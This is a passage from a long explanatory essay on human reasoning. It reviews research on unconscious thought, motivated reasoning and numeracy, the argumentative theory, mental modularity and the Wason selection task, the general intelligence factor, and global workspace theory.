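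Others had trouble repeating this. *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker, 2008) found little evidence for the effect across 17 experiments. Supporters replied that it appears only under certain conditions, but *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) failed to find it under the conditions that supposedly favoured it most.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues then tried again with 399 students under the same favourable conditions (*On making the right choice*, 2015). Each student made one choice after thinking and another after a word puzzle. They chose the best option 58% of the time after thinking and 62% after the puzzle, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 56% and 55%. Those first-choice results were almost eight times as likely with no effect of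 distraction as with an effect as large as supporters had reported.

The researchers also combined 61 results, including their own. Only 12 showed a statistically significant advantage for distraction, all from relatively small studies, and 4 showed one for deliberation. The average effect was 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.02 after correcting for results that had probably gone unpublished. Such corrections rely on assumptions about the missing studies, but the large replication does not. A separate meta-analysis of medical decisions, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), found no significant benefit either.

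This weakens Gilhooly's case a little, because his evidence that immediate breaks help includes an earlier meta-analysis, by Dijksterhuis and other supporters, of 92 decision studies. His experiments on creative tasks are separate and still need an explanation.

The failed replications don't show that unconscious thought is useless. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that most people had made up their minds while reading about the cars. If so, neither group did much thinking afterwards, and the experiment was a poor test of both conscious and unconscious thought.

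### Asking properly what people know

Newell and Shanks criticize Dijksterhuis's theory as part of a wider argument that psychologists have exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions by testing awareness badly and accepting surprising results too readily. They say a good test of awareness is reliable, covers the information that actually guided the decision, is given soon enough, and gives people a fair chance to show what they know.

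One example is a gambling game with four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run. People seemed to start choosing the better decks before they knew which ones were better. When later researchers asked more detailed questions, people turned out to know enough to explain their choices.

Maier's experiment meets these standards fairly well, since he asked immediately and about the right thing. But he had to press some people before they mentioned the hint, so their first answers understated what they knew. The criticism also mainly concerns what influences decisions. It gives no reason to think that people can report how "apple" came to mind, and nobody in these experiments seems to have done so.

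### Hidden work that depends on the goal

Hidden problem solving counts against the access claim whatever its mechanism, but it counts against general-purpose search only if the mechanism doesn't respond to changes in the goal. A navigation system doesn't show its calculations, yet it finds a new route when the driver enters a new destination. To test whether hidden problem solving can be redirected in this way, researchers have to change only the goal and see whether the result changes to suit it.

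Supporters of Dijksterhuis reported such evidence in a meta-analysis, where distraction helped more when people knew they would have to make a choice later. But Nieuwenstein and colleagues told all their participants that they would have to give an opinion, and found that distraction didn't help even with that goal.

In an experiment on finding uses for a piece of paper, a break helped even when people did not expect to return to the task. If unconscious work caused the improvement, it did not require people to intend to resume. Gilhooly suggests that a representation of the goal stays active unconsciously and strengthens any associations relevant to it. When one of these associations is a solution, it and the goal strengthen each other until both become conscious. On this account, unconscious work would depend on the goal even after the person had stopped thinking about it. This is still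 a proposal, and simple association could explain many of the same results.

The three-word puzzles could provide a better test. Researchers could show everyone "pine", "crab" and "sauce", ask some people for a word that goes with all three, and ask others which of the three things costs most. If "apple" became easier for both groups to read, association alone would explain it. If it became easier only for the first group, the hidden process would depend on the goal. Even then, the process might only be able to switch from one word puzzle to another, as a route finder can switch from Seattle to San Diego.

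## Checking whether reasoning is neutral between goals

A process that accepts any goal may still serve some goals better than others. Suppose a restaurant chain sells a navigation system that looks for traffic jams on the way to every restaurant except the chain's own. Drivers can enter any destination, but the system checks some routes less carefully. According to the neutrality claim, human reasoning does not favour some goals over others in this way.

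If reasoning is neutral between goals, people should handle the same evidence in the same way whatever they want to be true. Researchers can test this without asking anyone how their reasoning feels. People may reasonably think harder about a mortgage than about a sandwich, because a mistake would matter more. But two people who know the same things and would lose as much by an error should check a sum equally carefully, even if one hopes for a high total and the other for a low one.

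### Building a case for the welcome answer

Psychologists call reasoning motivated when people's wishes affect how they reason. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda argues that both kinds of goal influence which memories and rules of inference people use.

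People often reason better when their goal is to be accurate. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's studies, this happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements. The goal therefore seems to have changed how they took in the evidence, not just how they presented their conclusions.

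People with directional goals can't believe whatever they like. On Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. This creates an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that they have searched only part of their memory, or that they might have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

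For example, researchers led some people to see introversion as an advantage and others to see extraversion as one. Those with reason to want to be introverts recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. In a related study, such wishes had a limited effect on people's beliefs about themselves. Extraverts rated themselves as less extraverted when introversion seemed the better trait, but still as much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

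In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people hold bad news to a stricter standard than good news. They invented an enzyme deficiency and had students test themselves for it with a strip that supposedly reacted to saliva. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. Those who thought they were getting bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again. The students with good news had the same reason to wait, since their strips could also have changed colour late.

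### A table about guns

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this sort of bias. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. For some, the study was about whether a skin cream cured a rash. For others, it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers, which look like this in one version of the gun problem:

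| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share of cities where crime increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column and had to work it out themselves. Crime went up in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, so those cities did better. But two tempting shortcuts give the opposite answer: looking only at the top row, where there are 223 increases and 75 decreases, or only at the left-hand column, where there are 223 increases with a ban and 107 without. For other participants, the researchers swapped the headings "increased" and "decreased", which reversed the correct answer.

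Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, people with higher scores on a nine-question numeracy test did better whichever answer was correct. In the gun versions, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Among people who scored seven on the test, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people who scored three, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively to defend what their political group believes, an idea known as motivated numeracy.

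They suggest that people calculate when the easy answer is unwelcome. A conservative who glances at the table above sees an apparent rise in crime under the ban and stops there. A liberal dislikes that answer and looks again, and a numerate liberal then finds the right one. Similarly, the holidaymaker who adds up the cost and likes the total doesn't check it.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that this explanation involves plenty of motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. If Kahan is right about how the effect arises, people's wishes determine whether they do the calculation, but liberals and conservatives who do it divide in the same way. Kunda describes a similar theory in which people with different goals follow essentially the same steps but stop at different points. She thinks goals also change which beliefs and rules people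 consider, as the memories of introversion suggest.

### What larger samples found

The estimate of how much numeracy widened the political gap was imprecise from the start. The 20-point difference (45 versus 25) had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from about 4 to 36 points.

Early attempts to repeat the study were disputed. Ballarini and Sloman reported that they hadn't found the effect, but *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's project blog, points out that they were testing a way to reduce bias and questions whether theirs was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that other failed replications might be due to small samples of unusual people. In 2021, a preregistered replication (one whose plan was published in advance) by Persson and colleagues, with 3,000 participants, found no general tendency for numeracy to increase bias.

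Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered the complaint about samples. They preregistered their study and recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the panel was representative enough. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

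People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was smaller in the more numerate half (2 points) than in the less numerate half (19 points), though this difference could have been due to chance.

Other studies have had mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, asked 746 people about immigration. They say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues count the published version as a failure to replicate. An Australian study of climate change did find the effect, but *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that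 numerate people made smaller errors overall and leaned towards their own side about as much as anyone else. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no political bias among 1,114 people who read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

There is fairly good evidence of a modest political bias, at least on some topics, and even a modest bias is a problem for the claim that reasoning is neutral between goals. The evidence that skill with numbers makes the bias worse is poor.

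The bias also depends on how much work it takes to reach the right answer. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) used a table about whether support for extremism rose in towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. The bias shrank only slightly when they showed people the problem again with a written explanation of the calculation, but it shrank substantially when they put percentages in the table itself. The written explanation had also included the percentages, so perhaps people skipped it but noticed the figures in the table. This fits Kunda's view that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't find a reasonable-seeming justification for rejecting it.

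### When suspicion is sensible

People with different wishes usually also have different beliefs, and it is sensible to be more suspicious of a surprising result than of an expected one. Suppose 5% of students have an enzyme deficiency, and a test for it is right 90% of the time whether or not a person has it. Of 1,000 students, 50 have the deficiency, and 45 of them get a bad result. Of the 950 healthy students, 95 also get a bad result. Only 45 of the 140 students with bad results, about 32%, have the deficiency, while 855 of the 860 students with good results, more than 99%, are healthy.

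Even a perfectly neutral student who expected to be healthy should retake the test after bad news and accept good news at once. Ditto and Lopez's students may have behaved as they did because they expected to be healthy, not because they wanted to be.

The same difficulty affects the gun study. Someone who can't do the calculation may reasonably guess from what they already believe about guns, and someone who gets a surprising answer may reasonably check it, even though those beliefs in principle have nothing to do with what the table shows. Political identity correlates with such beliefs, so comparing liberals with conservatives can't separate the effects of what people want from the effects of what they expect.

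One remedy is to ask people beforehand what they believe, as Stagnaro and colleagues did. Adjusting for those beliefs reduced the effect of politics only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is some evidence that wishes matter, but a short question measures belief roughly, and political identity could still reflect beliefs that the question missed.

Yu and Opfer also measured beliefs, but their results support the opposite conclusion. In a study of 1,000 adults, they found no motivated numeracy when they sorted people by politics. When they sorted people by what they had expected the data to show, numeracy helped more with tables that matched those expectations, even tables about skin cream. Few people have a political stake in skin cream, so expectation looks like the better explanation. However, this analysis was unplanned. Oddly, people also read the skin-cream table correctly 37% of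 the time when it confirmed their expectations and 61% of the time when it contradicted them, the opposite of what a bias toward their expectations would produce.

A better design gives people a reason to want a conclusion to be true without giving them any evidence for it. In an experiment Kunda describes, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They liked that person more than the other two and rated that person's personality more favourably. They also gave the person more attention, but this didn't explain the extra liking. Expecting to date someone is no evidence that they are likeable, unless people assume that the experimenters chose a good match for them.

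The studies of introversion are less clear by this standard. If students learn that introverts do well academically, those with good marks have some reason to conclude that they are introverts. For medical tests, researchers could make good news surprising by telling people that nearly everyone has the deficiency. People should then check the good news more if expectation explains the extra checking, but still check the bad news more if wishes explain it.

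### Reasons for other people

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people produce arguments that convince others and judge other people's arguments. On this theory, bias in favour of one's own side is not a malfunction. Someone who wants their family to take the ferry has to find reasons for it, and can leave the others to find reasons against it. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, but demanding when they evaluate someone else's, since otherwise anyone could mislead them. It also predicts that they will reason better in a group that disagrees than alone.

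Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean thinking that involves attending to reasons. The brain also draws conclusions from evidence when someone recognises a face or catches a ball, but they don't count this as reasoning.

Much of their evidence about groups comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

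The correct choice is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, but the 4 is irrelevant because the rule also allows consonants to have even numbers. Only about one person in ten gets this right, although people do much better with some versions about social rules, such as who may drink alcohol.

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of college students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six students.

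If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of six has about a 43% chance (1 − 0.91⁶) of including at least one of them. The groups succeeded considerably more often than that. Twenty groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that some groups found an answer through discussion that none of their members would have found alone, rather than being persuaded by a member who already knew it.

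### Turning down one's own argument

Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested the idea that people are lazier about their own arguments in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved short logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments that other people had supposedly given for the same problems. For one problem, as in the choice-blindness experiments, the researchers showed participants their own answer and argument as if they were someone else's, and told them they had originally given a different answer.

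Some participants noticed that the argument presented as a stranger's was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't simply objecting to anything a stranger said.

These participants were evidently able to find the flaw but hadn't done so in their own work. That is hard to reconcile with an intellect that treats all arguments alike. But the trick made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that it contradicted their own answer. They may have looked harder because of the disagreement, and might have examined a stranger's argument as lazily as their own if it had agreed with them. Those who missed the swap may also have thought least about the problem to begin with.

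### Doubts about the argumentative theory

A theory that explains bias as good design for persuasion has to explain why biased arguers persuade people. Lawyers prepare for the other side's arguments because a case with an obvious flaw is easy to refute. Mercier and Sperber can answer that preparation takes effort, and that in ordinary conversation it is more efficient to offer a weak reason, hear the objection and respond to it. This is plausible when the listener is patient and the speaker gets a second chance, but a speaker in a job interview or a courtroom may not get one.

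The benefits of discussion also have simpler explanations. Six people are less likely than one to overlook the 7 in Wason's puzzle, whatever reasoning evolved for. General-purpose reasoners with limited attention would also do better in groups, so the groups' success doesn't favour the argumentative theory over its rivals.

People also find fault with their own ideas when they are alone. The chess player who thought aloud for 17 minutes kept going back to his candidate moves to look for flaws, though he had nobody to convince. A defender of the theory might say that he was arguing with an imagined opponent, or that working out chess moves isn't reasoning in the narrow sense. If it isn't, the theory leaves out much of the planning that the argument for general-purpose search is about, including Benito finding beds for thirteen people.

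The purpose an ability evolved for also doesn't determine what people can do with it now. Feathers may have evolved for warmth before any animal used them to fly. Similarly, reasoning could have evolved for argument and still be useful for planning a holiday.

### A hidden goal or a built-in purpose

Suppose someone says they want to know whether a handgun ban reduces crime, but is really looking for a respectable case that it doesn't. Their search will look biased to an observer who believes the stated goal. But a retargetable search for support for a conclusion should collect favourable evidence and stop when it has enough. The search might be working just as it would for any other goal, and the person would be wrong only about what the goal was. That would be a problem for the access claim, and perhaps for the authorship claim, but not for the claim that the search is retargetable.

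This defence needs evidence that the reasoning changes when the goal does, because otherwise anyone can excuse any bias by inventing a hidden goal. Some evidence comes from the experiments on accuracy goals, in which people who expected to justify themselves became less biased in several ways. People who had reason to want opposite traits also searched their memories in opposite directions.

If the methods suit only one purpose, a bias should persist even when people sincerely want to avoid it. Kunda lists several biases that do. Incentives or instructions to be accurate didn't stop people from exaggerating how predictable an event had been once they knew the outcome. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways but let useless information influence them more. Kunda suggests that accuracy goals help only if people have a better method, know that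 it is better and can call it to mind. Biases that persist could therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than methods that evolved for persuasion.

Even a mechanism built for persuasion could be retargeted to some extent, since a debater can argue for either side. But like a route finder, it would handle only one kind of problem, so it could argue for taking the ferry but couldn't find out when the ferry sails.

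A variation on Trouche's experiment could help distinguish a hidden goal from a built-in purpose. Researchers could pay people for every flaw they found in arguments they knew were their own. If people then did as well as they do with a stranger's arguments, their earlier laziness came from what they were trying to achieve. If they still missed flaws they would have caught in a stranger's arguments, the limitation would lie in their methods of reasoning. However, they might also miss a flaw because they still held the mistaken belief that had produced it.

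## Checking whether there is one intellect or many

Few people can solve Wason's card puzzle when the rule is about vowels and even numbers, but most can when it is about who may drink beer. Both versions seem to require the same inference, so the difference is surprising if a single intellect handles both. It doesn't refute the claim that there is only one, because a single intellect could find some subjects easier to think about. Researchers also need to know whether people use different methods for different subjects, and whether those who reason well about one subject tend to reason well about others.

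### Fodor's line between perception and thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, but that they don't do the thinking. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he called these mechanisms modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he attributed to them. A typical module handles a narrow subject, works automatically and fast, and produces fairly simple outputs. The rest of the mind can't inspect its intermediate steps. It has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a typical schedule. The most important feature is encapsulation, which means a module can use only its inputs and its own store of information.

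The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates encapsulation. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The person knows the lines are equal, but the visual system can't use that knowledge.

Fodor thought that perception and language are modular, while the central systems that form beliefs and make decisions are not. In central reasoning, anything a person knows may matter. The choice of a ferry could depend on a child's weak stomach or a news report about a strike. How well a belief is supported also depends on the person's other beliefs taken together, such as whether it makes the whole set simpler. An encapsulated system couldn't take all this into account.

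This gives the unity claim some support, because information about every subject has to be available to whatever does the reasoning. But several reasoners could draw on the same memory. Fodor also argued that central reasoning isn't modular without explaining how it works. He thought science makes progress by isolating parts that behave in much the same way on their own, and a process that can draw on everything has no such parts.

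### Modules for thinking

Evolutionary psychologists extended the idea of modules to reasoning, a view known as massive modularity. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that natural selection favours specialised tools because one machine rarely does two jobs well. A liver can't pump blood, and the circuits a woman uses to choose food would be bad at choosing a partner. They think each kind of problem needs its own "crib sheet" of relevant knowledge. Knowing about intentions helps people predict what a neighbour will do but misleads them about a falling rock. Rules of logic apply to every subject only because they contain no information about any of them, so a mind with only these rules would have to consider far too many possibilities.

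Cosmides and Tooby also explain why a modular mind might not feel modular. They compare consciousness to a president who hears the defence secretary's conclusions but knows nothing about the thousands of people who gathered the information. This explanation weakens the introspective case for a single general reasoner. It doesn't support modules, though, since a president could receive the same briefing from a single all-purpose agency.

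The evolutionary argument has a gap because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might solve the same problems equally well, much as one phone runs many apps. The argument also has trouble explaining how Benito can work out how to ship books abroad by Christmas, a problem his ancestors never faced. Cosmides and Tooby regard such modern abilities as by-products, just as people can surf because their ancestors evolved good balance. That makes sense for surfing, but they would need to say which specialised circuits combine to let Benito ship books.

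Peter Carruthers, whose theory of self-knowledge also denies that people observe their own decisions, argues that every mental system must be cut off from at least some of what the mind knows, because thinking has to finish in a reasonable time. But a system can have access to all of that knowledge without consulting all of it. For example, a route finder can store a map of the whole country and search only a few of its roads.

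Carruthers also needs a looser sense of "module" than Fodor's. He drops most of the nine marks, including strict encapsulation, and lets modules share parts. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he describes modules as separable working parts of the mind with significantly encapsulated processes. Sperber (2001) uses an even looser sense in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*. His modules can be as small as a single concept, and one of them takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and concludes "q", whatever the subject.

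Fodor complained that a loose enough definition of "module" would include anything with its own box in a psychologist's diagram. Under such a definition, a general-purpose search process could itself be a module, so massive modularity conflicts with the claim that the mind has one general reasoner only if different modules reason about different subjects.

### Catching cheaters

The best-known evidence for a reasoning module concerns social exchange. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) argue in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* that trading favours could evolve only among creatures that can detect cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. They therefore expected people to do well at Wason's task when breaking the rule meant cheating.

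Most people chose correctly even when the rules were strange. In one task, men of an imaginary tribe may eat cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, only if they have a tattoo on their face. Most participants correctly chose to check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Familiarity with the subject can't explain this result, and familiarity doesn't help much with descriptive rules such as "If I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice". But people have plenty of experience with privileges that come with conditions, so a general learner might have picked up the pattern.

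*Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) proposes another explanation, that people rely on what seems relevant when they read the problem. On this account, they work out consequences of the rule, starting with those that come to mind most easily, and stop once the rule seems relevant enough. They then pick the cards that test those consequences. If so, the task should become easy with a descriptive rule when exceptions to the rule are easy to picture and worth knowing about.

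Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe a test of this in which a prince boasts that his country has no economic problems and that everyone of working age has a job. Participants check whether this is true of four people. The exceptions are easy to think of because there is a word for them, "unemployed". In the control version, the prince says that everyone over 65 is without a job. The exception is then a working pensioner, who is harder to picture and less interesting.

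In another study, participants saw the same rule, that travellers to East Africa must be vaccinated against cholera, in different contexts. In one, the rule was no longer in force, and participants had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway. In that context, 71% picked the cards that could reveal obedience.

| Version of the task | Chose the two logically correct cards | Source |
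|---|---|---|
| Descriptive rules in general | 5–30% | Cosmides and colleagues |
| Social exchange, with possible cheating | 65–80% | Cosmides and colleagues |
| Everyone of working age has a job | 70% | Sperber and Girotto |
| Everyone over 65 is without a job | 25% | Sperber and Girotto |
| Cholera rule in force | 62% | Sperber and Girotto |
| Cholera rule no longer in force | 15% | Sperber and Girotto |

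The prince's boast shows that people can do well on this task when there is no cheater to catch. A cheater-detecting module might still exist, but it isn't needed to explain high scores. The relevance explanation doesn't support the claim of a single general reasoner either, because Sperber and Girotto attribute the intuitions to a different module that works out what speakers mean. They conclude that the task is a poor test of any kind of reasoning.

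Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, objects that the two kinds of problem have different logical structures. In the card puzzle, people have to find out whether the statement "If there is a vowel, there is an even number" is true. In the pub puzzle, the rule that under-18s must drink Coke already applies, so people naturally look for anyone breaking it. If Fodor is right, the two puzzles require different inferences.

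In *When Falsification Strikes*, Cosmides and Tooby answer with an experiment by Beaman, which measured how often people chose the card they usually overlook. That card showed an odd number in the vowel puzzle and a beer in the pub puzzle. Adding the words "It is a requirement" raised the rate from 25% to 40% for the vowel rule and from 65% to 90% for the pub rule. Fodor's distinction therefore matters, but switching from the vowel rule to the pub rule made a bigger difference. In their own experiment, Cosmides and Tooby kept the pub rule and changed only the forbidden drink on the card. When the drink was beer, 76% of people chose the card, compared with 53% when it was milk. Relevance could explain this too, since under-age beer drinking is the violation people think of.

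Cosmides and colleagues have more specific evidence. In their experiments, people were good at detecting violations of exchange rules only when these could reveal someone who meant to cheat. They did not look for accidental violations or ones that brought the violator no benefit. The theory had predicted this, although someone who prefers the relevance explanation could say that accidents seem less worth checking for. The card experiments establish that the subject of a problem affects how people tackle it, but not that a separate reasoner takes over.

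### Getting a problem to the right module

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that a mind made entirely of modules would face an input problem. If one module handles social exchange and another handles physical objects, some mechanism has to recognise which kind of problem has arrived. That mechanism must examine problems of every kind, so it can't be specialised. He also argued that computation works step by step on local information, so it can't account for how people use everything they know to find the best explanation of something. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker replied that this second objection applies to one kind of computer, the Turing machine, and that he had never claimed the mind was built like one.

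The psychologist H. Clark Barrett answered the input problem by comparing modules to enzymes. An enzyme floats among many molecules and acts only on those that fit it, so nothing has to deliver them. Similarly, perception could put its results in a shared pool, and each module could respond to whatever matched its template. Sperber suggests that modules compete for limited resources, so no mechanism has to select the appropriate thought in advance. Someone who sees a wet street usually infers that it has rained, but if they remember that cleaners wash the street on the first of the month, they may conclude that it was washed instead.

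These answers show that a modular mind doesn't need a central dispatcher. They explain less clearly how a module recognises the problems it is meant to solve. An exchange of money for a ferry ticket looks nothing like an exchange of babysitting for dinner, so some earlier process has to represent both as a benefit with a requirement attached. That process might consist of modules too, but then Fodor can ask how those modules recognise their problems.

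A mind made of modules also has to combine their results, for example when someone planning a holiday considers prices, distances and their children's moods. Carruthers proposes that language combines them, because a sentence can join words about any subject, as in "The cheap ferry would make Anna sick". In inner speech, the outputs of several modules could become a single thought that other modules can use. A person who attends to their inner speech would then find one stream covering every subject, whether or not one intellect had produced it.

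People who report little inner speech may be a problem for Carruthers's proposal that the language system combines thoughts. They did worse on verbal tasks in Nedergaard and Lupyan's experiment, but the experiment didn't test whether they were worse at combining information from different subjects. Carruthers could also say that the language system combines thoughts even when people hear no inner voice. But something still has to select which outputs the language system puts into a sentence.

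### Scores that rise together

The strongest evidence for a single intellect comes from mental tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He attributed this to a general ability, which he called *g*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), researchers have since found positive correlations across many tests, populations and cultures. The single factor that captures the most variation in scores typically accounts for 40–60% of it.

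One shared ability would produce this pattern, but so would many overlapping ones. Suppose each of four tests depends on three ingredients, and a person's score is the sum of the three. The ingredients all vary by the same amount from person to person, independently of each other.

| Test | One general ability | Overlapping processes |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | G + two skills used only here | A + B + C |
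| Arithmetic | G + two skills used only here | A + D + E |
| Visual puzzles | G + two skills used only here | B + D + F |
| Map reading | G + two skills used only here | C + E + F |

G contributes to every test in the middle column, while no process in the last column contributes to more than two. But in both columns, any two tests share exactly one of their three ingredients, so every correlation is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The main factor also accounts for the same share of the variation in both columns. Because all the correlations are equal, a researcher can find that share by adding one test's correlations with itself and the other three (1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 2) and dividing by the number of tests, which gives 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. The researcher therefore can't tell from the statistics which explanation is right.

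Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more realistic version of the last column. They think each test draws on several processes. Some processes handle only words or only shapes, while others, such as keeping information in mind and resisting distraction, are needed for a very wide range of tests. A weakness in one of these shared processes limits performance on every test that needs it, and strengths elsewhere can't fully compensate. On this theory, *g* summarises the scores and isn't itself an ability. Reasoning could still be somewhat unified, because most of it would depend on a common set of processes.

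A general factor also describes how individuals differ, which may reveal little about how any one of them works. Cars with better brakes probably tend to have better headlights, because expensive cars have better parts, but no single part does both jobs. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor among language models too. It accounted for 66% of the variation between them, more than is typical for people. The researchers declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because that would require testing spatial as well as verbal ability.

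Whether *g* is a real capacity is part of a larger dispute. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) contrast two views in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular environment, with no common scale. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked, a method that would work badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem in different ways, while a pluralist would say that the problem is the same only in an observer's description.

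Oldenburg and colleagues argue that such assumptions affect how researchers interpret evidence. When larger language models do better on many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better pattern matching on the tasks people chose to measure. They could disagree about human test scores in the same way. But realism differs from the unity claim because it compares minds with one another. A realist could believe that each human brain achieves universal intelligence through a hundred modules, and a pluralist could believe that each person has one intellect of a distinctively human kind.

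### What injury and practice add

If one intellect did all the reasoning, an injury to it should affect reasoning about every subject. Brain damage can remove the ability to recognise faces or see motion while leaving other abilities intact. This fits Fodor's view of perception but reveals little about thought. As evidence about reasoning, Cosmides and Tooby cite autistic children with normal IQs who struggle to infer what others believe, and children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who have severe learning difficulties but infer others' mental states well.

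The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little evidence that one kind of reasoning can fail while the rest of the mind works normally, which would suggest separate reasoning modules. Autistic people's difficulties with understanding other minds occur alongside differences in perception, planning and self-control, and patients who reason poorly about social exchange have other social impairments too. Even a selective impairment may not show that a separate module exists. In a 1987 study by Maljkovic, patients with schizophrenia did worse than other hospital patients on general logic problems but equally well at detecting cheaters. Detecting cheaters may use a separate system, or the logic problems may just have been harder.

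Some injuries affect reasoning broadly. In a 2010 study of 80 patients, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere did not. This is good evidence that much reasoning depends on shared machinery. But the regions could carry out several processes that many tasks need, as process overlap theory suggests.

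Studies of practice give less support to the claim that there is one intellect. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised remembering strings of digits and went from repeating 7 to repeating 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to treat groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 publications on memory training and found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning when the comparison group also did some kind of training. These results don't refute the claim, since a single intellect might exist and be hard to strengthen, but they show that people can get much better at one task without becoming better thinkers.

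People can apply a general method beyond the kinds of problems they learned it on. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and found that those people applied the rule to everyday problems, including kinds they hadn't seen in training. That would be hard to explain if each subject area had its own reasoner that shared nothing with the others. But separate reasoners could still share a method.

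## Checking whether a shared workspace explains the feeling of unity

Several reasoners could feel like one if people noticed only what passed through a channel the reasoners shared. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, proposes such a channel. Baars drew on early AI programs in which independent specialized modules wrote their results on a common "blackboard" for the others to read.

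On this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously at the same time. They compete to put their contents into a workspace that has room for very little. The winning content goes out to all the other processes, and the person becomes conscious of it. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes the result as a serial, very limited stream of consciousness that emerges from specialised processes working in parallel.

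Dehaene and Changeux (2011) describe how a network of neurons with long fibres could form such a workspace. They place these neurons mainly in the prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and in parts of the parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex.

### A name across the room

Suppose someone at a party is listening to a friend's story when a stranger across the room says their name. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* sets out the conditions under which a sight becomes conscious, and a sound would presumably go through the same steps:

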